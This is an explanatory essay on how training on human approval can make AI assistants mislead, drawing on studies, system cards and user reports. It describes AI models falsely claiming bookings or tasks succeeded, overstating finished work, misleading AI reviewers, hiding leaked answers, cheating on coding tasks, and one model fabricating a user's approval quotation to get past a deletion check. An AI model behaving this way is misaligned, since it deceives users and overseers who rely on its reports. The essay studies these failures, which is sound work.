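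Their *Bullshit Index* compares two measurements for each statement. The first is the probability that the model assigns to the statement when asked a multiple-choice question, which they treat as its belief. The second is whether it tells the user that the statement is true. The index is

1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the two. An index of 0 means that the model's claims follow its beliefs closely, and an index of 1 means that they are unrelated. A model that always asserted the opposite of its beliefs would also score 0, since its claims would still depend on them. A low index therefore doesn't guarantee honesty.

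The main experiment uses 1,200 scenarios set in a simulated shop. A customer choosing between three products can see only their prices and asks an assistant about a feature. The assistant has some or all of the product details. Liang and colleagues either told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. They compared small Llama models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

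When Llama 3 had no information about whether the product had the feature, it claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had been told that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The older Llama 2 changed by similar amounts. The index rose by 0.285, while the model's beliefs changed much less than its claims. The training seems to have left the model's information largely intact but made what it told customers depend less on that information.

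In one example, a customer wants a television with an OLED screen. Before the training, the assistant replied that the details of two televisions did not give the screen type, and that the third had a different type. Afterwards it said that the first two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks". The customer would probably rate the second answer higher, and might buy a television without an OLED screen.

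Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language:

- *Empty rhetoric* is fluent text that adds nothing of substance.
- *Paltering* means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.
- *Weasel words* are vague qualifiers, such as "studies suggest", that avoid a firm claim.
- *Unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence.

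All four became more common after the training, in the shop and in two other sets of questions. The team wrote one of these sets, BullshitEval, for this study. It has 2,400 scenarios in which assistants mostly recommend products or give advice. The other set is about politics. The table gives the increases, apparently in percentage points.

| | Shop | BullshitEval | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
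| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

The effect is several times larger in the shop, where customers couldn't check anything except the price. The increases of 4 to 10 points in the other two sets are probably a better guide to what happens elsewhere. An AI model also did the counting, using categories that people find hard to apply. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label the same kind of text, their agreement with each other was 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI model matched the majority's label in 70 to 90% of cases. The results on false claims are more reliable, because it is much easier to tell whether an assistant said that a television has a certain screen than whether a sentence is empty.

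Liang and colleagues also looked at how each kind of language affected the quality of customers' decisions. Paltering did the most harm after the training, nearly twice as much as before. Empty rhetoric, the kind closest to workslop, had no measurable effect. That makes sense in a shop, since a customer can ignore a flowery sentence and still buy the right television. Such sentences are harder to ignore for a colleague who has to carry out a plan full of them, but the experiment did not measure the time people spent reading or repairing text.

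These models came from the same team's earlier experiment comparing immediate feedback with feedback given in hindsight. They show what happens when a developer trains a small model mainly to satisfy customers who can't see the facts. Companies that sell AI assistants usually combine several rewards, some of which check accuracy, so the size of the effect in the shop doesn't apply to their products.

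### When users supply the ratings

Ratings come from paid raters and from users. Paid raters follow written guidelines and judge answers to other people's requests. Users rate answers to their own requests, usually with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji, and don't have to check anything. Developers get these ratings for free and have a commercial interest in pleasing users. Chatbot Arena falls between the two, because its visitors write their own requests but compare two answers side by side.

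The best-known failure involving users' ratings was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

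According to OpenAI's fuller account a few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because it scored well on the company's evaluations and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage.

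The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new reward used. If people like being flattered, a flattering model will do well in such a trial, and the company will see no sign of a problem.

OpenAI's account is an early explanation of its own mistake, not an experiment. The company had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and did not publish a test of the new reward alone. Sycophancy is also a different fault from producing work that only looks useful. Still, OpenAI had access to the training data and little reason to exaggerate the role of its reward, so its account deserves some weight.

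Meta has published a study that is closer to an experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would get a heart emoji. They used those predictions as one of three rewards in training the chatbot, alongside helpfulness and safety. They then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how much the heart reward counted.

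The version with the strongest heart reward received 28% more hearts than the version without it, but its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. A version with a weaker heart reward gained 9.7% more hearts and lost 4% in helpfulness. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye at every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, although vague requests often need them.

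Saying goodbye too early is silly rather than deceptive, and it is easy to spot. But the trial had real users and a control group, which the OpenAI evidence lacks. It also shows that the effect has limits. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, and the milder version gained hearts without repetitive goodbyes.

### Lying about a booking

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used AI models to play the users, because it would be unethical to let a model practise deceiving real people. In one setting, the user asks an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Over several rounds of training, the assistant stopped mentioning it and began to say that the booking had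 succeeded. This closely resembles the theoretical example of an agent that hides a failed installation, but here the behaviour emerged from training.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent this by having another AI model remove conversations with harmful answers from the training data. This stopped the assistant from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. That question is much harder to recognise as a fault, because a considerate assistant might ask it too.

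In another setting, users described a harmful habit to an assistant acting as a therapist, and only 2% of them would reward it for encouraging the habit. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect this, and an average rating across all users would also hide it.

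The main weakness is that the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour, and real users might notice a missing booking soon enough to complain. They also admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic. But real users can't see a failed tool call either, and they do rate an assistant's answer before they leave for the trip it claims to have booked.

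They also explain why paid raters should be harder to exploit. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user's messages reveal a lot about what that person wants to hear. Carroll, who helped lead this study, also co-wrote a critique of Wen and colleagues' experiment. He and his co-authors on the critique accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened with users' feedback in real products. They doubt that the experiment shows much about how strong the effect is with paid raters.

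### Newer models

Most of these experiments used models that were small even at the time, and current assistants are far more capable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call the earlier evidence for amplification "mostly observational". They prove that training increases agreement with users' false beliefs when answers that agree are overrepresented among those with high rewards. In their experiments, reward models often favoured such agreement, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They didn't ask people to judge the results.

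Their mathematics suggests one reason why a better model might be affected less. If a share *p* of a model's answers already agree with a false belief, then a small amount of training changes that share in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*) × the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting.

The value of *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time, so the same biased reward has roughly a thirteenth of the effect on the second model. A biased reward therefore has much less effect on a capable model that nearly always gives the correct answer, although heavy training can still make a rare answer common if its reward is high enough.

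People also give more capable models harder requests, which the models may not be able to answer correctly. Replacing Llama 2 with a current model may therefore shift the problem from reading-comprehension questions to harder tasks such as business plans, rather than remove it. No published study seems to have repeated Wen and colleagues' test of human evaluators with a model from 2026, on either easy or hard tasks.

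Evidence from a commercial product suggests that developers can at least notice when a reward stops working. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's role-playing chatbots, trained mainly on annotators' preferences. For version 12, the reward model scored the new answers higher more than 70% of the time, but real users' engagement fell. The chatbot also began using far more emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning, and the next three versions did better with users.

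They could catch the problem because they also measured user engagement, which didn't come from the reward model. Engagement is a reasonable measure for a chatbot meant to entertain, but it would be a poor one for an assistant that writes reports, because people can spend hours on a bad report.

### How strong the case is

The evidence is strongest for training on users' immediate reactions. In Meta's trial with real users, this training raised approval while a measure of helpfulness fell, and OpenAI has described a similar failure in one of the most widely used AI products. Simulations provide good evidence that such training can also teach a model to lie about its work, but nobody has shown this in a controlled trial with real users.

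There is moderate evidence that small models become more misleading when their reward depends on people or programs that don't have access to the truth. The clearest evidence is the false claims in Liang and colleagues' shop experiment, and Wen and colleagues' programming result adds a different kind of support.

There is only weak evidence that standard training on paid raters' judgments makes assistants better at misleading people, which is the claim people most often cite Wen and colleagues for. The reading experiment can't support it, and when Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing stories, training made the model considerably more accurate. Their finding doesn't refute the claim either, because it is a single result with one reward model and nobody tested whether the remaining mistakes had become more convincing.

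None of these studies measured workslop directly. They counted false answers, misleading phrases and emojis, but did not test trained models' reports on people who had to use them. Approval-based training plausibly contributes to reports like the business plan, and a developer would be wise to assume it does when choosing what to reward. But nobody yet knows how much of the workslop in offices comes from this training, and how much from models that lacked the necessary information or senders who did not read what they sent.

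## Do current AI agents overstate what they have done?

Hollow work does more damage when the agent reports that the job is done, because a user who reads only the final summary has no reason to look further. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described this behaviour in detail in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), drawing mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that a program couldn't easily check, the models often stopped early, said they had finished, listed what they had achieved, and played down or omitted the gaps.

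In one small research project, a user asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse" and try out some further ideas. (The reversal curse is the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" often can't work out that B is A.) The user told the model that it was working on its own and should be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project or did less than the user had asked, and didn't mention this in its report.

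The parts the models skipped were usually the harder ones. Their reports tended to include long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks, which made the job look finished without showing that it was. But when Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically said right away that it had not.

In another example, the task was to rewrite a program to use "async", a style of code that lets a program do other things while it waits. Opus 4.5 wrote a plan that made this goal clear, but then added async versions of most functions, left the program using the old ones, and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When asked whether it had made the program use async, the model said no.

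In a third case, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the agent told Greenblatt that the task was done. He discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. This is the clearest of his examples, because recognizing that the script had failed required no judgment.

### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls the general tendency *apparent-success-seeking*. An AI with this tendency acts to appear successful across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other goals. He mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks in training, because hiding a failure can score better than admitting it, as in the example of the report with two gaps. A model may then learn to skip the experiments most likely to fail and to avoid finding its own mistakes. Greenblatt's agents tended to avoid testing whole programs from start to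 finish, and instead ran narrow tests that were almost sure to pass.

He works outside Anthropic and says he is guessing about the cause. He also says the models hardly seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks, a separate problem that he thinks has partly different causes. That problem may be closer to what went wrong with the business plan.

Greenblatt thinks the behaviour comes from a mix of habits that were rewarded in training, with motivated reasoning contributing. He does not infer a deliberate plan to deceive. The models admitted to gaps when asked, and he had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct lie that was obviously intentional.

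One of his own examples doesn't fit this description well. To stop agents from quitting early, he required them to output a sentence like "I have thoroughly completed the task and gone through the entire checklist" before they could finish. They sometimes output it when it was false, which he calls "clearly a lie". It could still have been a habit, since the sentence was the only way to end the task and a model may output it for that purpose without meaning it as a claim. Either way, a user who relied on the sentence would be misled.

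### When another AI reviews the work

An obvious remedy is to have a second copy of the model review the work. Greenblatt did this routinely, and it helped. On fairly simple cases, a reviewer he had told to distrust existing write-ups gave a reasonable picture of the work. Reviewers also often told an agent that it was greatly overselling its results.

But the agents' write-ups also misled reviewers. When a reviewer pointed out a missing part, the agent might call it a documented limitation or say there had been no time for it, although nobody had set a time limit. Reviewers often accepted these excuses. They were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what kind to look for, and occasionally missed it even when they had been told. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews.

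In one case, several agents had separately tried to improve a numerical score, and Greenblatt asked another agent to describe their approaches and merge them. One approach was blatantly cheating. The merging agent's summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to work this out but didn't say so, and Greenblatt wasted time having the agent combine and tune the results. When he asked about cheating, the agent immediately confirmed it.

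He also found that reviewers' assessments could be poorly correlated with real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. This is especially harmful if a user has several agents attempt the same task and keeps the one that the reviewer likes best. Suppose that one run in ten cheats without the reviewer noticing, and that such a run always gets the top score. A user who runs one agent ends up with a cheating run 10% of the time. If she runs five and keeps the best, the chance is

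1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

With ten agents it is 65%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how running more attempts can make the result worse when the reviewer can be fooled.

A reviewer should do better if it examines the work itself instead of the agent's description of it. Lijo's AI reviewer caught every planted error once it could check every line against the accounts, which is encouraging, but a research project rarely comes with correct answers to look up. Using the same model as author and reviewer may add a further bias. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Hiding the author's identity from the reviewer would be a simple precaution.

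Greenblatt estimates that instructions and reviews tailored to his problems resolved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one. The instructions and reviews also made the work slower and more bloated. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good because the model spent so long going through the steps.

### How far one user's experience goes

Greenblatt is an expert, but his account consists mostly of impressions and examples, with few counts. He also used the models in an unusual way, leaving agents to work alone for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability. He expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with the model on ordinary code. Anthropic has since replaced both models.

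Other users described similar faults in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. One wrote that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something in a program and then called the failing test a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether the test had failed before. Another quoted Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who had used Claude to write a paper. When Schwartz asked for a plot with a standard uncertainty band, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. These cases suggest that the problem isn't unique to Greenblatt's methods, though people with bad experiences are probably more likely to join such a discussion.

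Models may sometimes overstate their work because they can't assess it accurately, and a commenter on the Redwood Research post asked how to distinguish this from misrepresentation. The quick admissions are the best evidence on this question. If a model can immediately admit that the program doesn't use async, it could have included that in its report.

However, an agent can take a pointed question as a hint that something is wrong. Greenblatt notes that models sometimes did this when asked to look for issues, and Wynter's agents similarly edited correct code when told to fix any problems. A fairer test, which Greenblatt does not report, would ask the same question of agents that had finished everything and count how often they wrongly said they hadn't. The result wouldn't change the conclusion about the failed script, because the agent could read the error messages.

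Limited memory explains part of the early stopping. A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take in at once. Opus 4.5 had a window of 200,000 tokens and often declared a task finished just before running out. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and left tasks badly incomplete much less often, but it still tended to stop too soon after perhaps 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, with plenty of room left. Limited memory also doesn't explain why a model would fail to mention that it had stopped early.

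Vague instructions could explain other cases. Greenblatt says that Opus 4.5 left work unfinished on large tasks with "fuzzy specifications", and an agent may honestly interpret a task more narrowly than its user intended. Vagueness is a poor explanation for the async program, since the model had stated the goal in its own plan.

### Replies and forecasts

In the most substantial reply to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current AIs "pretty aligned" accepted Greenblatt's description and now thinks the behaviour is more common than they did before reading it. But the employee attributes it to simple learned habits, which are easier to detect than a strategy and less likely to do serious harm. A few years ago, many researchers thought that AIs this capable might scheme against their developers or systematically hide their mistakes. The employee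 sees little sign of either, and thinks people should give more weight to these good surprises.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He would have expected models that cheat this much to try harder to cover it up. Another commenter thought he was being too generous, because everything he described could come from AIs trying as hard as they could to do what training would have rewarded.

The evidence is mixed. The admissions favour the employee's view, because a model trying hard to look successful should not admit its failures when first asked. But when Greenblatt closed one loophole in his checklist, the agents often found another excuse to stop, which one would not expect from a fixed habit. Perhaps the models learned in training to satisfy automatic checks and AI reviewers but had little practice at deceiving a person who asks them directly.

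Several commenters attributed the problem partly to AI agents' limited capabilities. One pointed out that AI companies have commercial reasons to fix these faults, because they get in the way of automating AI research, and doubted that safety researchers need to work on them. Greenblatt partly agrees. He expects reasonably quick improvement on faults that are easy to notice and measure, but is sceptical that commercial incentives alone will fix the rest, which customers may never notice.

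Another commenter replied that many tasks that are hard to check now will be easier to check later. After six months, a strategy paper's predictions have come true or not, and companies could ask users how the advice turned out. That should help when people follow the advice and it produces a clear result within months. It is less useful when nobody carries out the plan, or when the plan succeeds for other reasons.

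Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using AI. He thought there was about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where experts often disagree.

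The forecasts, which run until April 2027, apply to tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A new model that did his old projects perfectly would not by itself make him right. This is sensible, because people give better models harder work, but it makes the forecasts difficult to judge, since a fixed set of tests can't settle them.

### What developers have measured

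Anthropic measured some of this behaviour directly for its June 2026 system card, which covers Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. In one test, a model received 500 prompts requesting tasks such as running code or querying a database, but had no tool for doing them. It failed if it made up the output and led the user to believe that it had used a tool. Another 500 prompts referred to missing material, such as a file that had not been attached, and a model failed if it invented that material.

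*Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the card by the digital agency Digital Applied, also highlights a test of how often models summarised their coding work dishonestly.

| Behaviour | Earlier models | Mythos 5 / Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest summary of coding work | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2%; Opus 4.8: 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Pretending to have used a missing tool | Mythos Preview: 15%; Opus 4.7: 11%; Opus 4.8: 5% | 13% |
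| Inventing missing material | Mythos Preview: 6%; Opus 4.7: 8%; Opus 4.8: 9% | 18% |

Dishonest summaries fell very sharply, though part of the fall may be because Sonnet models are a smaller and cheaper line than the others. The results in the other two rows got worse in June. Anthropic says this is because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which also helped it answer more factual questions correctly. Anthropic originally built the tool test from prompts on which Opus 4.6 had failed, so the 13% isn't an estimate for everyday use.

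A third test was closer to agents' real work. Anthropic gave its models problems to solve using the company's internal systems, and deliberately set loose permissions so that answers could leak. It checked whether models that saw a leaked answer disclosed the leak in their final reports. Only Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so without being told to. Even when explicitly told to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen one.

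When Anthropic asked directly, the models disclosed what they had done in the vast majority of cases, which matches Greenblatt's experience. Describing the use of leaked answers as "cheating" made all of them less likely to mention it. A stern warning against cheating may therefore make a model's report less honest, at least if the user doesn't also ask the model to disclose any cheating.

In a simpler test, Anthropic planted flaws in data or in the analysis code. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both noticed every flaw, but Mythos 5 was less explicit about them and more likely to present them as deliberate choices by whoever wrote the code. A reader in a hurry might not realise that anything was wrong, and a test that only checks whether the model mentions a flaw would not detect this difference.

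Anthropic calls this test and its other tests of diligence "toy" evaluations. It says their short length makes them less useful for predicting behaviour on long tasks, where such failures are most likely. So the rate of dishonest summaries could be much higher in projects like Greenblatt's than the 4.6% found in this test.

The June card also describes failures from the company's own use of Mythos 5. In one, the model said that it had tested some work from end to end when it had not. In another, it reported a new software release as healthy without checking properly. During the same review, it repeated another agent's claim that the release had caused an alert, but the alert had gone off three and a half minutes before the release. The user had to find all three mistakes. After the third correction, the model said that its prose "kept compressing away the load-bearing detail".

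Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, released in September, is less likely than previous models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. It also invents inputs less often, so the June setback may have been temporary. This result comes from an automated audit, in which another AI model sets up a situation, plays the user and supplies the output of any tools. Anthropic can run many such conversations, but it says the audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of agents working together, the conditions Greenblatt described.

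Anthropic also monitors its staff's use of the models. In one case, a safety check required the user's approval before a deletion, and Fable 5.1 supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic found such ways around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. That is reassuring about everyday use, but the figure covers all kinds of requests, most of which probably gave the model no restriction to get around. It doesn't measure how often a model misreports its progress when a difficult task goes wrong.

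Cheating on impossible coding tasks is a related measure, because it produces work that seems to succeed. Greenblatt was alarmed that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, still cheated about 20% of the time when told not to, and he called this similar to earlier models. But *Section 4a*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's April system card, gives a rate of 37.5% for Opus 4.6 under the same instruction. The drop from 37.5% to about 20% is a substantial improvement, which Greenblatt seems to have understated.

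He has better reasons to be cautious about system cards in general. Companies work to improve the measures they publish, so those measures may improve more than the behaviour does. Anthropic's cards also described Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as well behaved, which was not his experience. But Anthropic does publish unflattering results, including that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the September assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but noted some omissions, and Anthropic published its comments. This is a better review than one based on the draft alone, though Mythos 5 is closely related to the model being assessed.

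Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that testers found them clearer communicators than earlier versions. Clear reports are easier to check, but they can still be wrong. The models' system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in an exercise with teams of scientists. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Such errors overstate the value of the work rather than how much of it is finished, and are harder for a non-specialist to notice.

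All of these measurements are of Anthropic's models. Some people told Greenblatt that overselling was less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but those accounts were second-hand and predate GPT-6.2 Astra, so they are weak evidence about OpenAI's current model. False reports from Anthropic's models appear to have become rarer on short tasks, with at least one setback. It is much less certain that they have become rarer on long projects that are hard to check.

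### Handing safety research to AI

Greenblatt is most worried about research on AI safety. The current plan for managing the risks of advanced AI depends on having AI do much of this research, probably in a hurry, and perhaps on handing nearly all of it to AI soon afterwards. Some safety research consists of experiments with clear results, but much of it is conceptual work, where experts disagree about what counts as progress and checking an argument can be almost as hard as coming up with it. He found that agents overstated their work the most under these conditions.

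Research on making AI more capable usually has clearer measures of success than safety research, such as whether a model trains faster. Unreliable reports would therefore slow safety research more, and it could fall behind even if both fields used the same agents. Greenblatt thinks the difference is modest for now. He expects it to grow as companies fix the faults that matter most commercially, because those fixes may not carry over to conceptual work.

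The danger grows if AI also judges whether the next generation of models is safe. Suppose an agent skips the hardest part of a safety assessment and describes the rest as a thorough review. A second agent reads the write-up and agrees, and the developer releases the model. This can happen even if neither the agents nor the developer want a bad outcome. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* similarly describes an AI that largely wants to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to reduce the risk from later models. Greenblatt also describes ways a stronger form of apparent-success-seeking could lead an AI to seize control, but these require systems far more capable than today's.

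Honest reporting would not be enough to make delegation safe. A commenter on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* imagined a case in which developers fix the misreporting, but models still can't reliably solve hard safety problems and instead produce solutions that look good both to people and to the models themselves. Asking such a model whether it had finished would not reveal the problem, because its honest answer would be yes. The commenter thought this might be the more serious problem, because people can at least notice misreporting in everyday tasks.

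For now, it makes sense to delegate safety experiments whose results somebody can reproduce, and to be much more careful with conceptual work. Greenblatt thinks that delegating conceptual work will require evaluations on open-ended tasks that are very hard to check, and that these evaluations are difficult to construct. He wants safety researchers to concentrate on making AI useful for such tasks, and to leave problems like unfinished refactors to companies whose customers will complain about them.

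## Do benchmarks of professional work test whether the work can be used?

Anyone who hands work to an AI agent needs to know how often the result will be usable. The usual evidence is benchmark scores, but benchmarks differ in how work is graded. On some, a judge picks the better of two pieces of work. On others, a program runs tests or a grader checks the work against a list of requirements. On a few, people decide whether a client would accept the work in place of a professional's, which comes closest to measuring its value to the people who would use it.

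### Votes on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena turns its visitors' votes into ratings with the same Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models. Nobody has to use an answer before voting for it, so the ratings measure perceived quality. Long, neatly formatted answers have tended to win. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who worked on the site, added a term for style to the formula:

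chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + b·s)).

Here *s* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and *b* is how strongly voters favour length. The researchers estimated *b* and the ratings together from the votes. If voters tend to choose the longer answer whichever model wrote it, *b* accounts for those wins and they don't raise the model's rating. The researchers added similar terms for headings, lists and bold text, but length mattered far more. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

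The correction makes it harder for a developer to climb the rankings by padding answers. But it can't distinguish padding from a longer answer that explains more, so it may also penalize thorough models. It adjusts only for features that somebody thought to count, so a confident tone or an invented source can still win votes.

### What experts prefer

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval also relies on preferences, but the judges are professionals who study the work for much longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and film editing. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list and some international standards.

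OpenAI's published results are based on 220 of the tasks. Experts from the relevant occupation read the request and its files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. A single preference score combines the two, even though a wrong figure can harm the recipient far more than an ugly slide.

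According to the experts' explanations of their choices, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, and GPT-5 mainly because of bad formatting. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and didn't deliver it, or ignored the reference data. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated. Because the experts had a professional's version to compare with the AI's, they could spot an omission more easily than a colleague who receives only the AI's business plan.

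Formatting alone can affect the score. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a long instruction, mostly about checking its files for visual faults. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Removing the squares makes a report easier to read but doesn't improve the analysis.

Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they judged about 29% of its losing work unfit for use, including 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. They preferred GPT-5's version in 23% of these comparisons, and mostly considered the rest of its work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of the time, so perhaps 18% of all its work was unfit for use.

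### A hundred times faster, or 1.12 times

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the announcement of GDPval, states that leading models can complete the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The professionals needed 404 minutes on average and GPT-5 about four and a half, which makes it about 90 times faster. But the announcement also says that the comparison counts only the time the model takes, not human oversight.

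Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the effect of including it. Suppose an expert asks GPT-5 for a draft and spends 109 minutes reviewing it, the average time that GDPval's graders took. If the draft isn't good enough, she discards it and does the task herself. GPT-5's drafts beat the professional's work 39% of the time, so she has to start again in the other 61% of cases. Her average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes.

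The speedup is 404 divided by 360, or 1.12 times. If she instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough, she needs 2.6 drafts on average, which takes 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39 times. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, trying even one draft would make her slower than working alone.

Lijo points out that even a perfect model would give only a limited speedup. The expert would never have to redo the work, but she would still wait 4.5 minutes and spend 109 minutes reviewing, so the speedup can't exceed 404 / 113.5 = 3.56 times. A model that answered instantly would raise this limit only to 3.7. Better drafts can't raise it further unless they also take less time to review or she can trust them enough to skip some reviews.

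Which drafts she decides to redo also matters a great deal. The table applies the same formula to four cases, assuming that waiting and reviewing always take the same time.

| Case | Drafts she keeps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keeping only drafts that beat the professional's | 39% | 1.12 |
| A model that equals or beats the professional 74% of the time | 74% | 1.85 |
| GPT-5, redoing only drafts that are unfit for use | about 82% | about 2.2 |
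| A perfect model | 100% | 3.56 |

GPT-5 therefore does better in the third row than a much stronger model does in the second, only because the expert accepts work that is good enough. Many employees would accept such work too, and they would be right to do so for an internal memo.

The 109 minutes is a rough stand-in for real review. Graders had to read the request and the files, which a person who set the task already knows. But they only had to decide which version was better, whereas somebody who signs a report has to be sure that its figures are right. The 404 minutes is also uncertain, because a summary table in the same paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would raise the limit to about five times. None of these figures accounts for the effects of mistakes that the review misses.

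GDPval scores have since risen a lot. GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026, at 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI.

More recent scores often come from GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It uses an AI judge to compare models' work with each other's, not with a professional's. The software company Vellum lists September scores of 1853 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1824 for Claude Opus 5 on the benchmark's second edition. If the points follow the usual Elo scale, Fable would win about 54% of comparisons between the two. But the scores would be the same whether both models produced excellent work or work that no client would pay for.

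### Tests and checklists

A test suite can show that a program does certain things, but METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests. Newer coding benchmarks are meant to cover what maintainers care about. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI coding company Cognition, is designed to measure whether a patch is good enough to merge into a real project. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports scores of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Even the leading model's patches miss that standard about half the time, though the tasks may be harder than the ones a typical programmer gives an AI.

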